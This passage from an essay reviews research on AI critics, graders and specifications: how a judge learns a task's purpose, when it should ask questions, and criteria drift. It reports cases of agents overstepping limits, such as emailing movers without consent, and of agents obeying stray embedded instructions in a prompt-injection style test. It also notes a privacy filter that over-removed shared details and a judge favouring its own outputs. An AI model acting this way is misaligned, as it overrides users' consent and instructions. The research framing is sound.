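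The last rule decides a case in which Evan asks his assistant to find out what the building manager still needs before Evan moves in. The manager replies that the assistant should get an insurance certificate from the movers. Three models given only basic instructions emailed the movers in every run. A grader who knew only that Evan wanted to move in smoothly might well have approved, but the email counts as a violation because Evan had not agreed to it. A critic in this case needs to know the limits on what the assistant may do as well as the goal.

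Neither of the criteria about Carla gives a reason. The assistant might write that Evan has "a family emergency". This is harmless if Harriet only wants to keep her diagnosis private, but it may reveal too much if she doesn't want anyone at Evan's office to suspect that she is ill. With one more clause giving the reason, the grader would know which of these applies.

The study also contains a specification gap. One of the assistants, made by the company Wajo, has a filter that removes private details from messages. In most of the messages it changed, the filter removed something the user had asked to share, such as travel dates. Some recipients were left without information they needed, but no grade changed. The researchers found this by reading the messages. They work for Wajo and were testing their own product, and they have not yet measured how well the model grader agrees with people.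 Their study is therefore better evidence of how to write a purpose down than of how well graders apply it.

### Who can confirm the specification

A written purpose helps only if it is the right one, and nobody can confirm this from the text alone. Councilman and colleagues state the problem in terms of sets. Let U be the set of programs that the user would accept, and let ⟦s⟧ be the set of programs that satisfy the formal specification s. If s captures everything in a good request, then

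U ⊆ ⟦s⟧

so every acceptable program satisfies the specification, but some unacceptable ones may satisfy it too. A machine can test whether a program belongs to ⟦s⟧. It cannot test whether the program belongs to U, because the request has no formal meaning and part of what the user wants is in neither text. Councilman and colleagues conclude that only the user can make this comparison, and they regard this as a property of the problem that no better design would remove.

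Lahiri agrees that only the user can judge whether a specification is correct, and proposes having the user validate it. TiCoder does this with examples. Councilman and colleagues use a formal language close enough to English for a non-programmer to read. They also propose showing the user any choices in the program that the specification didn't cover, such as installing extra software. On 21 tasks, their verifier confirmed correct programs in 83% of cases and identified incorrect ones in 92%, but these tests left out the user's review of those choices.

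Users and experts can approve a bad specification. Lahiri describes one for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. The specification required every element of the result to appear in both lists and allowed no repeats. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but a program that always returned an empty list would have satisfied it. An automated method found the fault by altering correct outputs and checking whether the specification still accepted them. A critic can therefore help the person validating a specification, as long as somebody has supplied outputs known to be correct.

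Other researchers have tried to reduce the user's part. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, observe that having a model write the formal specification "only relocates the trust problem". Their method has a model formalise the same request in two deliberately different languages, and accepts the result only if a solver proves the two versions equivalent. Compared with the best alternative, this raised the share of accepted specifications that were correct by 12.0% on one set of programming tasks and by 42.9% on another. The method catches translation mistakes, and sometimes the two versions disagree because the request itself is ambiguous. But if the request does not mention a supplier, two faithful translations will both leave the supplier out. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026)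 also reports that its measures, which include verification results, do not fully capture whether a specification is faithful even to the written requirement.

Validation by the user is a good answer when the evaluator is also the requester. The manager might spend ten minutes on a specification and then use it for a hundred summaries. But somebody who understands the purpose still has to recognise when the specification is wrong, which the hired rater could not do. The evaluator now applies their understanding to the specification rather than to each output, which may take much less of their time.

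### Cases nobody foresaw

Even a specification that the user has approved covers only the cases somebody thought of. Lawyers and economists know this problem from contracts. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, give the example of a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The promise looks complete, but the parties probably do not intend the seller to deliver if a hurricane destroys the crop, or the buyer to pay if the peas are rotten.

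Contracts stay incomplete for several reasons. The parties cannot imagine every case, and working out and writing down the ones they can imagine takes effort. Some terms would be useless because no court could check whether anyone had kept them. Sometimes the parties deliberately leave a term open because they expect to know more later. All of these reasons also apply to a manager writing a rubric.

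Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also draw on economic research into jobs that an employer can only partly measure. If a school pays teachers by their pupils' test scores, the teachers may neglect creative problem-solving, which the tests do not measure, so a fixed salary can work better. Similarly, if a requester writes down only the easily checked part of a purpose, outputs can get worse once an AI developer trains a system to score well on that part.

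The main reply to the objection is that contracts work even though they are incomplete. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare a robot with a person hired to carry boxes across a room. Neither the robot's reward nor the person's contract mentions the vase that later appears in the way. The robot knocks the vase over, but the person walks around it because they know that people disapprove of breaking things and that a court or an employer would hold them responsible. Law and custom supply the terms that the parties left out. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield expect any robust solution for AI to need something similar, but they consider programming a community's norms in directly as hopeless as writing a complete contract.

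Language models have learned from a vast amount of human writing, so a critic built on one would probably object to the broken vase without being told to. That makes the reply more convincing than it was in 2018. The reply works for the vase because almost everyone wants vases left intact, but a critic can't infer from general custom that a particular board is thinking of dropping one supplier this month. A requester can therefore leave out what anyone would assume and use the available words for what is specific to the task.

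### The regress of interpretations

A different objection applies even to a text that covers every case, because somebody still has to interpret it. Its best-known source is Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). Wittgenstein imagines a pupil who has learned to continue a series by adding 2. After 1000 the pupil writes 1004, 1008 and 1012, and believes he is going on in the same way. The teacher could explain what "the same way" means, but the pupil could misunderstand the explanation too, and if every rule needs another rule to interpret it, the explanations never end.

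If the manager tells a critic that the board will decide about a supplier, the critic might reject any summary that does not recommend a decision. If the manager then adds that the summary should not recommend anything, the critic might reject one that calls two of the incidents serious, because it takes this as a hint that the board should drop the supplier.

Wittgenstein thought that people usually follow a rule without interpreting it, because they have learned a shared practice. Most pupils write 1002 after 1000, and people who have worked with board papers know that "serious" is a description. Shared background usually ends the regress after a sentence or two. So the objection shows that a written purpose depends on readers who already share enough with its writer, not that writing it down is futile. How well AI judges work with written criteria has to be measured.

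The errands study shows that the regress can continue even under detailed rules. Olieslagers and colleagues read all 239 violations that their graders had flagged across six versions of the assistants. They classed 96 as clear harms, 15 as grader errors, and the other 128, more than half, as harms that a careful reader could dispute. But the graders had assessed 1,037 runs, all designed as traps, so such disputes affected about one run in eight.

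### One more sentence in the supplier request

Suppose the manager adds a sentence to the original request that names the supplier and says the board will use the summary to decide whether to drop that supplier. In Zave and Jackson's terms, the critic now has the requirement R and part of the domain knowledge K. It can identify that the three original criteria are not enough and justify rejecting the summary that lists the 9 incidents under "equipment". It can also rank its objections, because omitting the supplier now matters more than omitting a date.

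The sentence could help a critic notice omissions that the narrower instruction to state how many incidents involve each supplier would allow. If the supplier's 9 incidents included the only two in which somebody was hurt, a bare count would still satisfy that instruction. A critic that knew about the decision could point out that the board should hear about the injuries.

But the sentence leaves unclear what counts as having "had a part" in an incident. If operators misused the supplier's machines in 4 of the 9 cases, the board may want a count of 5, or a count of 9 with an explanation. The board also cannot tell whether 9 out of 40 is a bad record without knowing what share of the equipment comes from this supplier. If the supplier provides half, 9 is fewer than one would expect. The incident reports may not include that share, and then neither the AI system nor the critic can supply it.

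The sentence also leaves out the lawyers who will read the board's papers and the software that may cut documents off at 500 words. It could even introduce a new fault. An AI system that knows about the decision may spend 400 of its 500 words on the 9 incidents and make the supplier look worse than the reports justify, and a critic that checks for relevance to the decision may approve the result. The manager could add a sentence about each of these points, but would have to think of them first.

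## The case that a capable critic can work out the purpose or ask for it

Few managers would think of everything that matters, such as the lawyers and the board's software, before sending a request. Some people think managers don't have to, because a capable critic can work out most of the purpose from what it knows and can look up, and can ask the manager about the rest.

For the supplier summary, such a critic would know roughly why managers ask for short summaries of incident reports, and the 500-word limit suggests a reader with little time. If it can open the manager's calendar and mailbox, it may find a board meeting on Thursday and a message from a board member complaining about the supplier. The manager may also have sent back last quarter's summary with a note asking for supplier names. If the purpose is still unclear, the critic can ask what the board will use the summary for.

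People who hold this view accept that a judge needs information about the task's purpose, but they don't think anyone has to write it down first or that the evaluator has to be the one who understands it.

### The request as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) shows how a machine could infer a goal from an imperfect statement of it. The statement is a reward function, a formula that scores a robot's behaviour. Robots normally treat this formula as the definition of what the designer wants, but in inverse reward design the robot treats it only as evidence.

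"Inverse Reward Design" gives the example of Alice, who writes a reward function for a robot that should reach a target quickly and prefer dirt paths to grass. She forgets that the robot might meet lava. A robot that follows her reward function literally may drive into the lava. A robot that uses inverse reward design takes into account that Alice had only lava-free places in mind. In those places, penalising lava would not have changed the robot's behaviour, so the lack of a penalty is no evidence that she doesn't mind lava.

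The method assumes that designers tend to choose formulas that give good results, judged by their true goals, in the situations they have in mind. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible goal:

P(w | w̃, M̃) ∝ [exp(β · wᵀφ̃) ÷ Z̃(w)] · P(w)

Here w̃ is the stated goal, w is a candidate for the true goal, and M̃ is the situation the designer had in mind. wᵀφ̃ is the value, measured by w, of the behaviour that the stated goal would produce in M̃. β is how carefully the designer chooses, Z̃(w) is the sum of the same exponential over every goal the designer could have stated, and P(w) is the probability of w before the designer stated a goal.

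The supplier summary can serve as a small example. Suppose the manager either wants to know the most common types of failure (probability 2/3) or wants to decide about a supplier (1/3). The manager could have sent the plain request or one that also asked for figures by supplier. The critic assumes that the results would have had these values for the manager:

| Request | Value if the purpose is failure types | Value if the purpose is the supplier |
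|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1 | 0.2 |
| With supplier figures | 1 | 1 |

Let β be 2. A manager interested in failure types would be equally happy with either request, and so would send the plain one with probability 0.5. For a manager interested in the supplier, the probability is e^0.4 ÷ (e^0.4 + e^2), or about 0.17. The manager did send the plain request, so the probability that the purpose is the supplier becomes

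(1/3 × 0.17) ÷ (1/3 × 0.17 + 2/3 × 0.5) ≈ 0.14

The critic has treated the missing supplier figures as a sign that the manager does not need them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this kind of reasoning to how people understand "some of the apples are red" to mean that not all of them are.

Now suppose the manager was thinking of last quarter's reports, when each supplier made only one kind of equipment. A summary grouped by type would then have shown the suppliers too, so the plain request would have had a value of 1 for either purpose. As in the lava example, the missing figures give a critic with this information no evidence about the purpose, so the probability stays at 1/3.

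The critic can use other clues in the same way. If it finds the board member's complaint, and such a message is 20 times as likely when the manager is thinking about the supplier, the probability rises from 14% to 77%.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on simulated maps. The designer's map had no lava, but lava covered 5% of the test maps. The robot avoided it reliably in simple versions of the task, but less well when a classifier trained only on the familiar terrains first labelled each square. The robot also had to plan for the worst of the goals it considered plausible in order to avoid the lava. A robot that plans this way will also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold, and a critic that worked this way would reject any summary that might fail some plausible purpose.

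The method cannot find a goal that was not among the candidates it started with. If the critic gives the supplier a prior probability of zero, no message from a board member will raise it. The method also treats designers' mistakes as random, but requesters' mistakes often are not. The manager may leave the supplier out of the request because the board has talked about nothing else all week. A critic that puts more trust in the manager's request then does worse, and with β at 5 instead of 2, the probability of the supplier falls to 2%. The method also assumes that there is a true goal to find. The follow-up paper, *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), describes it as one that the designer "knows implicitly".

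### When a question is worth asking

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected follow-up questions to the designer to be the key to dealing with badly stated goals. But questions take up the requester's time, and a critic that asks about everything saves nobody any work. It should ask when the loss it expects from a wrong guess exceeds the cost of interrupting:

(1 − p) × L > c

where p is the probability that the critic's best guess is right, L is the loss if it is wrong, and c is the cost of the question.

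Suppose that passing a useless summary wastes an hour of the manager's time and that answering a question takes two minutes. A critic that puts the probability of the supplier at 14% expects to waste about 9 minutes by guessing, and one that puts it at 33% expects to waste 20, so both should ask. But the critic that thought highly of the manager and put the probability at 2% expects to waste only about 1 minute, so it passes the summary without asking. Because the calculation uses the critic's own probabilities, the critics that most need to ask may be the least likely to do so.

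A question also has to be likely enough to bring out the missing information. If "Is there anything else I should know?" prompts the manager to mention the board's decision only one time in five, it saves less than 2 minutes on average and is not worth asking.

### Tests of inference

Most recent tests are of AI systems that do the work rather than critics that judge it. They still show how well models infer what a request leaves out, which a critic would also have to do.

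Mavali, Pape and colleagues (2026), in *No More, No Less*, started with 89 tasks that an AI agent carries out through a computer's command line. They shortened each instruction until Claude Opus 4.7 could no longer do the task from the instruction alone. They put the missing details somewhere the agent would naturally look, such as a comment in a program or the output of a command, and added an unrelated instruction beside them. They tested ten agents, counting only runs in which the agent came across the details and the task was one it could do with the full instruction. Each agent completed the task in between 57% and 85% of those runs.

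The agents were much worse at recognising what did not matter. GPT-5.5 made the best use of the missing details but obeyed the unrelated instruction 73% of the time, compared with 6% for Claude Opus 4.7. In one task, the agent had to recover records from a damaged database, and a note beside the useful details contained an instruction to save the operating system's kernel version to a file. GPT-5.5 treated the instruction as part of the job, while Claude Opus 4.7 ignored it because it did not come from the user.

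Models were more likely to follow stray instructions that resembled the task. One model, MiniMax M2.7, resisted 88% of those unrelated to the task but only 50% of those that mentioned the same tools. A critic searching the manager's mailbox would have the same difficulty, because a site manager's wish for a comparison of sites would look much like a board requirement. Filtering out stray instructions with software did not solve the problem. With one filter, GPT-5.4 mini followed almost none of them, but the share of tasks it completed fell from 36% to 1% because the filter also removed useful details.

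Mavali and colleagues dropped six tasks because Claude Opus 4.7 could still do them after they had cut 75% to 95% of the instructions. One of the shortened instructions was just "Fix the proof in plus_comm.v". The result supports the view that models can fill large gaps, but a file with a broken proof leaves little doubt about what its owner wants, whereas the 40 incident reports leave a lot of doubt.

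OpenAI's *GDPval* benchmark (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), built from real work in 44 occupations, comes closer to the manager's kind of work. It normally gives the model the full context, but the researchers also tested prompts cut to 42% of their original length on average, which left out where to find particular data, how to approach the problem and what format to use. Expert graders rated GPT-5's work lower with these prompts, and the model struggled in particular to work out the context. Some of the drop may be due to the missing format instructions rather than a misunderstood purpose. The test also covered only one model, which newer ones have since overtaken.

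In *Evaluating 5W3H Structured Prompting for Intent Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, Peng (2026) gave three language models 60 tasks, each written as a short request and as two longer prompts that stated details such as the audience, purpose and method. An AI judge scored the 540 outputs from 1 to 5 on how well they served the user's actual intent. The short requests stated no purpose, so the judge had to infer the most likely one.

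In business tasks, the average score rose from 3.82 with a short request to 4.50 with a longer one written in ordinary prose, a large effect (d = 0.895, where d is the difference measured in standard deviations). For travel plans, it fell from 4.80 to 4.53 (d = −0.547). Peng attributes this to ambiguity, since nearly everyone who asks for a Tokyo itinerary wants much the same thing, whereas a request to analyse the online education market could come from an investor, a student or a school. Telling the judge to consider the purpose also changed its verdicts. It scored outputs from short requests higher on overall quality (4.90 against 4.53) but those from longer requests higher on intent (4.61 against 4.34).

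The study had no independent record of what any user wanted, so these scores do not show that the judge guessed correctly. A 4.80 for a travel plan means that the plan matched the judge's idea of what travellers want. A small survey in the same study gives more direct evidence. In Peng's system, a model expands a short request into eight parts, including the purpose and the audience, which the user then corrects. Of 20 users surveyed, 17 called the model's first draft accurate or highly accurate. The respondents were existing users of the platform answering from memory, and Peng is affiliated with a company that shares the platform's name.

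### Tests of asking

Models do better when they get answers to their questions. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) removed information from a standard set of software problems and found that models performed up to 74% better when they could interact with a user.

But models often do not ask. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) gave three models a tool for asking the user questions and tested each in 100 sessions of underspecified office work. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When GPT-5.2 and Sonnet 4.5 did ask, their first question came on average almost halfway through the work, after they had already acted on a guess.

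*Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) describes an extreme test that replaced the whole task description with "xxxx" and let models either act or ask what the task was. GPT-5.6 Sol acted without asking in 81.3%, 36.7% and 94.6% of its responses in three simulated environments. Some models' responses stated that the task was missing, but the models acted anyway.

How much asking questions could help also depends on what is missing. In 20,160 runs, *AM-Bench* recorded agents' requests for clarification but did not answer them. It then estimated how much answers would have helped by replacing the result of each run that contained a question with the same system's average result on the full instructions. When the goal was missing, this raised the share of runs that finished the task and kept all its rules from 12.5% to 36.6%. When the rules were missing, the share rose only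 from 0% to 3.2%, because the agents seldom asked about them.

How often an agent asks for clarification depends on its harness, the software that manages a model's context and tools, as well as on the model. The same benchmark ran five models in four harnesses. Agents asked for clarification in 26.6% of the underspecified runs in one harness, and in between 8.5% and 10.7% in the other three. A low rate therefore doesn't show that a model is incapable of asking.

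Li, Wu and Meng (2026) argue in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* that telling a model to ask is not enough. In their experiments, prompted models either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to get the missing information. They propose training with two rewards. One depends on how much the user's reply raises the probability of the right answer, which teaches the model how to ask. The other depends on whether the request was ambiguous, which teaches it when to ask.

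Training can also reduce the burden on the requester. *Asking What Matters* (2026) describes a model trained to ask relevant questions that users can answer. The model matched GPT-5's results on software tasks while asking an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1. But a simulated user supplied the answers, and a real requester might be slower, vaguer or unavailable.

Critics could therefore ask much better questions than today's models do by default. The tests give stronger evidence that a capable critic can ask for the purpose than that it will.

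### Wrong guesses that nobody sees

When a critic guesses the purpose of a task, it judges the output against that guess. If it decides that the manager wants to know about failure types, it will give the supplier summary a high score, and the score won't show that the critic guessed.

Something similar already happens with research agents, which search for documents and write long reports with citations. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) first collected two weeks of three junior researchers' conversations with these agents and picked out 203 cases in which a researcher had reworded a query after seeing the answer. In 176 of them, the final wording added information to the original, most often the scope of the question, such as a period or a place.

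They then removed the same kinds of information from benchmark questions and gave both versions to three agents. In most comparisons, when the question lacked the scope or the exact technical terms, the reports met significantly fewer of the needs expressed in the original. The citations still supported the reports' claims about as well as before, so a reader who checked them could have missed that a report answered a different question. The agents' searches also drew less on the user's words and more on terms that appeared in neither the query nor any document they had found. In most cases, the agents showed no sign of noticing that anything was missing.

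A critic that has to guess the purpose can state its guess. If the verdict began "I assumed the board wants to know which failures are most common", the manager would see the mistake in seconds. Wen and colleagues found that reports that stated an assumption lost more quality than reports from agents that noticed nothing, in three of the four conditions. This may not count against stating a guess, because the agents probably noticed only the more serious gaps, as the researchers suggest, and nobody was there to correct the assumptions. Stating a guess therefore works only if somebody who knows the purpose reads it. The hired rater doesn't know the purpose, so would have no reason to object.

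### Critics that misread the request in the same way

A second opinion is less useful if it comes from the same source. Suppose the AI system writing the summary and the critic each overlook the supplier in 30% of such cases. Both overlook it 9% of the time if their errors are independent, but 30% of the time if they are the same model and always guess alike, in which case the critic catches none of the omissions.

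Peng's judge gives some reason to worry because it was DeepSeek-V3, which had also written a third of the outputs. On short requests, it gave its own outputs an average of 4.93 for serving the user's intent, compared with 4.15 and 3.95 for those of the other two models. It may have rated its own outputs higher because it had guessed the same purpose when writing them or because it preferred its own style, and the scores cannot distinguish between these explanations.

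A critic from another developer may help, but models from different developers can misread a task in the same way. For example, all six models tested by Councilman and colleagues copied a file from the wrong machine. Giving the critic different information may help more. A critic that has read the board member's message can catch the mistake even if the same model wrote the summary.

### The requester's authority

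Some people argue that only the requester has the authority to say what was wanted, so a critic's prediction, however accurate, cannot replace the requester's word. In the same way, a deputy may know for certain that the manager wants to drop a supplier, but knowing this does not cancel the contract.

The objection is strongest for permissions. In the errands study by Olieslagers and colleagues, an assistant that emailed the movers might have predicted correctly that Evan would agree, but it still broke the rules because he had not agreed. The results of *AM-Bench* suggest that agents do worst here, since they rarely ask about unstated rules. Knowing more about the requester would not fully solve this, because correctly predicting that someone would consent is different from having their consent.

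The case for asking is also strong when the requester has not yet decided what the task is for. The manager may not know whether the board needs a recommendation or only the figures. No file or message contains the answer, and a critic that supplies one is making the decision for the manager. Wen and colleagues argue that agents should learn to distinguish uncertainty that more searching can resolve from missing information that only the user can provide.

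Defenders of the view can reply that asking respects the requester's authority, because the critic then relies on the requester's answer. They can also reply that requesters can delegate authority as well as work. A manager who tells a deputy to use their judgement has accepted in advance that some guesses will be wrong, and could accept the same from a critic for summaries that are easy to redo. Both replies seem right, but they limit the view. The critic may act on its guess only where the requester has allowed it to and mistakes are easy to reverse. Otherwise it has to ask, and someone who knows the purpose or can decide on it has to be available to answer.

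### Hired raters also guess

The objections to a critic guessing the purpose also apply to people. A hired rater who sees only the request also has to assume a purpose, may not notice doing so, and has no authority to decide what the purpose was. At present, critics may agree with experienced raters almost as often as those raters agree with each other. In the main GDPval tests, experts compared pieces of work from their own occupation, and two experts agreed 71% of the time. OpenAI's experimental automated grader agreed with the experts 66% of the time. However, the experts and the grader all had the full request, and agreement among outsiders does not show that any of them judged as the requester would have.

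This is a good argument for replacing hired raters with critics. The critic may even have an advantage, because a manager might let it search a mailbox that no outside rater would see, and it can send a question at any hour. The argument is much weaker when the alternative is the manager, who knows why the board wants the summary, or the deputy, who heard the board raise the supplier.

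## The case that the purpose becomes clear only while judging

Even the manager may not know exactly what the summary should contain until they have one to read. They might ask for the supplier's incidents, see "9 of 40", and only then realise that the board will want to know how many of the 9 were serious. Some people think this is the normal case, and that the full purpose isn't known to the evaluator or written in any document in advance, because people work out what they want partly by looking at what they get.

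If they are right, the manager cannot fully understand the purpose before starting to judge, or write a complete rubric before seeing any summaries. A critic that asks the manager what is missing will get no useful answer, because the manager does not know yet.

People ran into this problem before they used language models. *Machine Teaching* (2017), a paper on how people teach software to classify things, calls it concept evolution. In its example, someone labelling which web pages are about gardening first accepts pages about botanical gardens, later decides they don't belong, and has to relabel them.

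### EvalGen and criteria drift

Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, describe the same problem in people who judge AI outputs. They built a tool called EvalGen, which helps a user produce checks for the outputs of a prompt:

1. GPT-4 reads the prompt and suggests criteria. The user can edit these, write their own, or grade at least five outputs before seeing any suggestions.
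2. GPT-4 writes several candidate checks for each criterion, as Python code or as instructions for an AI judge, and the tool runs them on the outputs.
3. While this happens, the user grades outputs with a thumbs up or down.
4. For each criterion, the tool keeps the check that agrees best with the user's grades, then reports how well the whole set agrees.

The tool measures agreement with two numbers. Coverage, c, is the share of bad outputs that the checks fail, and the false failure rate, f, is the share of good outputs that they fail by mistake. The score is the harmonic mean of c and 1 − f:

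alignment = 2c(1 − f) ÷ (c + 1 − f)

In a test on 100 product descriptions, EvalGen's checks caught 73% of the bad outputs and wrongly failed 39% of the good ones, for an alignment score of 66%. An older tool that chose the criteria without human input scored 54%. On 84 medical outputs, the two tools scored the same.

Nine practitioners who had built software with language models then tried EvalGen for up to 40 minutes each. They had to produce checks for a prompt that told GPT-3.5-Turbo to pick out up to three well-known entities from a tweet, and not to extract hashtags as entities.

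Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they came across a new kind of bad output. The same five also reinterpreted criteria they already had. For example, two participants at first failed any output that included an entity that wasn't a proper noun. After seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns. Several participants went back and changed earlier grades. Another twice marked an output as bad only to stay consistent with earlier grades. Because EvalGen uses the grades to choose its checks, this would have pushed it towards a standard that the participant no longer held.

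Shankar and colleagues call this change criteria drift. People need criteria to grade outputs, but grading helps them define those criteria. They conclude that it is "impossible to completely determine evaluation criteria prior to human judging". They doubt that more time would have let participants finalize their criteria, because participants were adapting them to the outputs they saw. They compare this to a court, where new cases keep leading judges to reconsider the standard.

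That is a strong conclusion to draw from a small 2024 qualitative study whose participants had answered a Twitter post seeking people interested in this problem. The study shows that criteria drift happens, but not how common it is.

The participants were also not requesters, since nobody was going to use the extracted entities. One of them did not want "Nike" extracted from the hashtag #Nike, while another wanted the name without the symbol. A company that counts mentions of its brand would want the name too. The participants had no such use in mind, so they may have been inventing a purpose as they went along, which a real requester would not have to do.

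### Refinement or a reaction to the outputs

In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) looked for drift among people who knew their subject. In 2024 they asked five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten lay users to write criteria for three requests each, such as one for advice on losing weight. Participants wrote their first criteria after reading only the request. They then read three AI answers and added or revised criteria. Five language models did the same.

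Some of the additions look like improvements. One dietitian considered the diets recommended in an answer harmful and added a criterion ruling out the paleo diet and carb cycling. Other additions copied what the answers contained. One answer began by calling a cereal a poor choice, and a dietitian then required answers to say "right away" whether a product was ideal. Before seeing the answers, the dietitians had written no criteria about how understandable an answer should be, but they added or revised an average of 4.2 afterwards. The criteria of experts, lay users and models also became more alike, often because they all described features of the same three answers.

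Szymanski and colleagues therefore ask how much of this is real drift and how much is overfitting, which in machine learning means that a model fits its training examples so closely that it does badly on new ones. They advise developers to collect experts' criteria before the experts see any outputs and to bring the experts back later to look for errors and omissions.

Their study leaves the question open, because every participant saw the answers. Some might have thought of the same additions if they had spent another 15 minutes on the request. The researchers also did not test whether the later criteria led to better judgements than the earlier ones.

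### Attune and ValiAssist

Two tools from 2026 show in more detail what people revise. *Who's Keeping Score?* (Chopra, Shankar and colleagues, 2026) describes Attune, which scores collections of records such as essays or patient descriptions. A model compares pairs of records and gives its reasons, which Attune turns into a list of criteria. Attune then finds scores that contradict as few of the comparisons as possible and shows the user rules that describe each score. The user can edit the criteria or the rules, or drag a record to a different score.

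Eight experts in medicine, law, education and AI evaluation used Attune for 35 to 40 minutes each. Five added one or two criteria and five deleted between one and three, mostly near the start. For example, an emergency surgeon added the patient's age after noticing that blood loss is more dangerous for children. After these early changes, the experts rarely edited the list and spent most of the remaining time changing how the criteria combined into scores.

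This suggests that people can decide fairly quickly which things matter but need longer to decide how much each one matters when they conflict. The manager would have the same trouble weighing them against each other. But Attune had drawn its criteria from the records, so the experts may have had little left to discover, and no new records arrived that could have led them to revise the criteria. Three of the researchers had also worked on EvalGen, so this evidence is not fully independent.

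*ValiAssist* (Tang, Abulikemu and colleagues, 2026) studied 16 programming instructors who checked AI-written feedback on students' code. When an instructor corrects one piece of feedback, the study's tool infers a rule, such as "when the feedback contains a full solution, remove it". The instructor can edit the rule and apply it to other students' feedback. For comparison, the instructors also used a version of the tool in which they described their criteria in ordinary language.

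With ValiAssist, the instructors edited their criteria an average of 2.75 times while checking a larger set of feedback, compared with 0.44 times in the plain-language version. They also ran the checks 49 times in total, compared with 26. Tang and colleagues call this "progressive specification", because instructors learned where a rule should stop applying by seeing its results. One instructor wrote five criteria in the plain-language version and never revisited them, even though the feedback they accepted violated most of them. How much drift researchers observe therefore depends partly on how easy it is to revise criteria in a given tool.

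With ValiAssist, the feedback that instructors approved met 91% of their own criteria, compared with 57% without it. An instructor could raise this figure by either improving the feedback or loosening the criteria, so it does not show that the revisions were improvements. Some instructors also had little to discover about their criteria. Five of the 16 preferred to describe them directly, and in an earlier trial the more experienced participants could often state a rule from the start.

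In most of these examples, the criteria changed while the purpose stayed the same. The surgeon wanted to rank patients by urgency both before and after adding age as a criterion. In Zave and Jackson's terms, the specification S changed because the surgeon remembered domain knowledge K, but the requirement R did not change. The surgeon could see that age was missing only because they already understood what the ranking was for.

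### Three readings of drift

When an evaluator's criteria change, the evaluator may have discovered what they had wanted all along, changed their mind, or been swayed by the outputs they saw. Any of these could explain the change in the proper-noun criterion. The two participants may have realised that one stray common noun had never bothered them, decided that a mostly correct list was good enough, or just got used to the mistake.

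The dietitian who ruled out two diets was probably making a discovery, since they would presumably have objected to those diets the day before if anyone had asked. If most drift is like this, a written rubric can become nearly complete, provided that its author grades some outputs before finishing it. One EvalGen participant suggested at least 20. If a fault occurs in a share q of outputs, the chance of meeting it at least once among n outputs is

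1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

so 20 outputs will reveal a fault that occurs in 10% of cases with a probability of 88%, but one that occurs in 2% of cases with a probability of only 33%. The author would need about 100 outputs to have a similar chance of seeing the rarer fault. This reading supports the claim that the evaluator must understand the purpose first, as long as understanding includes being able to recognise a bad output without being able to describe it beforehand. That is close to what Naur meant by having a theory.

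Of the three readings, a change of mind is the only one in which part of the purpose did not exist until somebody judged an output. Suppose one summary estimates what each incident cost, and the manager decides that the board should consider costs, which nobody had planned. The old rubric was correct when the manager wrote it, and grades given under it were not mistakes, but it is now out of date. Rubrics therefore need dates and somebody responsible for revising them. Evaluators also have to keep in touch with the requester, because the purpose they understood last month may have changed. The manager is entitled to want something new, but a hired rater who does so is judging a different task.

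If seeing the outputs shifts the evaluator's standards, the revised criteria may be worse than the original ones. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) reports on people who assessed chatbot answers over several rounds. They became more familiar with the criteria but not necessarily more accurate, and they found answers with more references more credible, without consistently checking how good the references were. Similarly, a manager who has read ten tidy summaries grouped by type may start to think that this is what a summary looks like. A critic's comments could have a similar effect. If this happens, a rubric written before anyone saw an output is the best record of what the requester wanted, and anyone who revises it should have to give a reason based on how somebody will use the output. Understanding the purpose first matters most under this interpretation, because the evaluator has little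 else to rely on.

### An experiment to tell the readings apart

Researchers could find out what drift consists of by having people grade the same outputs again later, but they seldom do. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) cites a count of more than 80,000 papers in the ACL Anthology, an archive of research on language technology, of which only 56 reported whether the same person gave the same labels at different times. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) describes a study that others could follow, in which people labelled the same texts before and after a long period of annotation. This kind of comparison can show that judgements have changed, but it needs additions to show why.

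The participants should be requesters who will use the outputs themselves. The experiment could then run as follows:

1. Each participant grades 20 varied outputs as good or bad overall, then writes down their criteria.
2. One group works through 50 outputs that share a conspicuous feature, such as a table at the top. Another works through 50 that lack it. A third group thinks about the task for the same length of time without seeing any outputs. Everyone then revises their criteria.
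3. Two weeks later, everyone grades the same set of fresh outputs, half of them with the feature, and regrades some of the original 20.
4. Independent judges apply each participant's original and revised criteria to the first 20 outputs and compare the results with the participant's first grades.

The readings predict different results:

| Reading | Revised criteria of the two groups that saw outputs | Match with the first 20 grades | Grades two weeks later |
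|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Mostly agree | Revised criteria match better | Follow the revised criteria |
| Change of mind | May differ | Original criteria match better | Follow the revised criteria |
| Pull | Each favours the outputs its group saw | Original criteria match better | Move back towards the original criteria |

The match with participants' first grades is the most useful test of whether they discovered what they wanted. If they wanted it all along, it should have influenced those grades before they could put it into words.

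The third group is needed because people are not perfectly consistent. If its members change 12% of their grades on the repeated outputs and those of the other groups change 18%, only the 6-percentage-point difference needs explaining. This inconsistency may be small enough to work with. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) showed people the same pairs of AI responses again after a substantial delay, in reverse order, and found that their ratings were highly stable.

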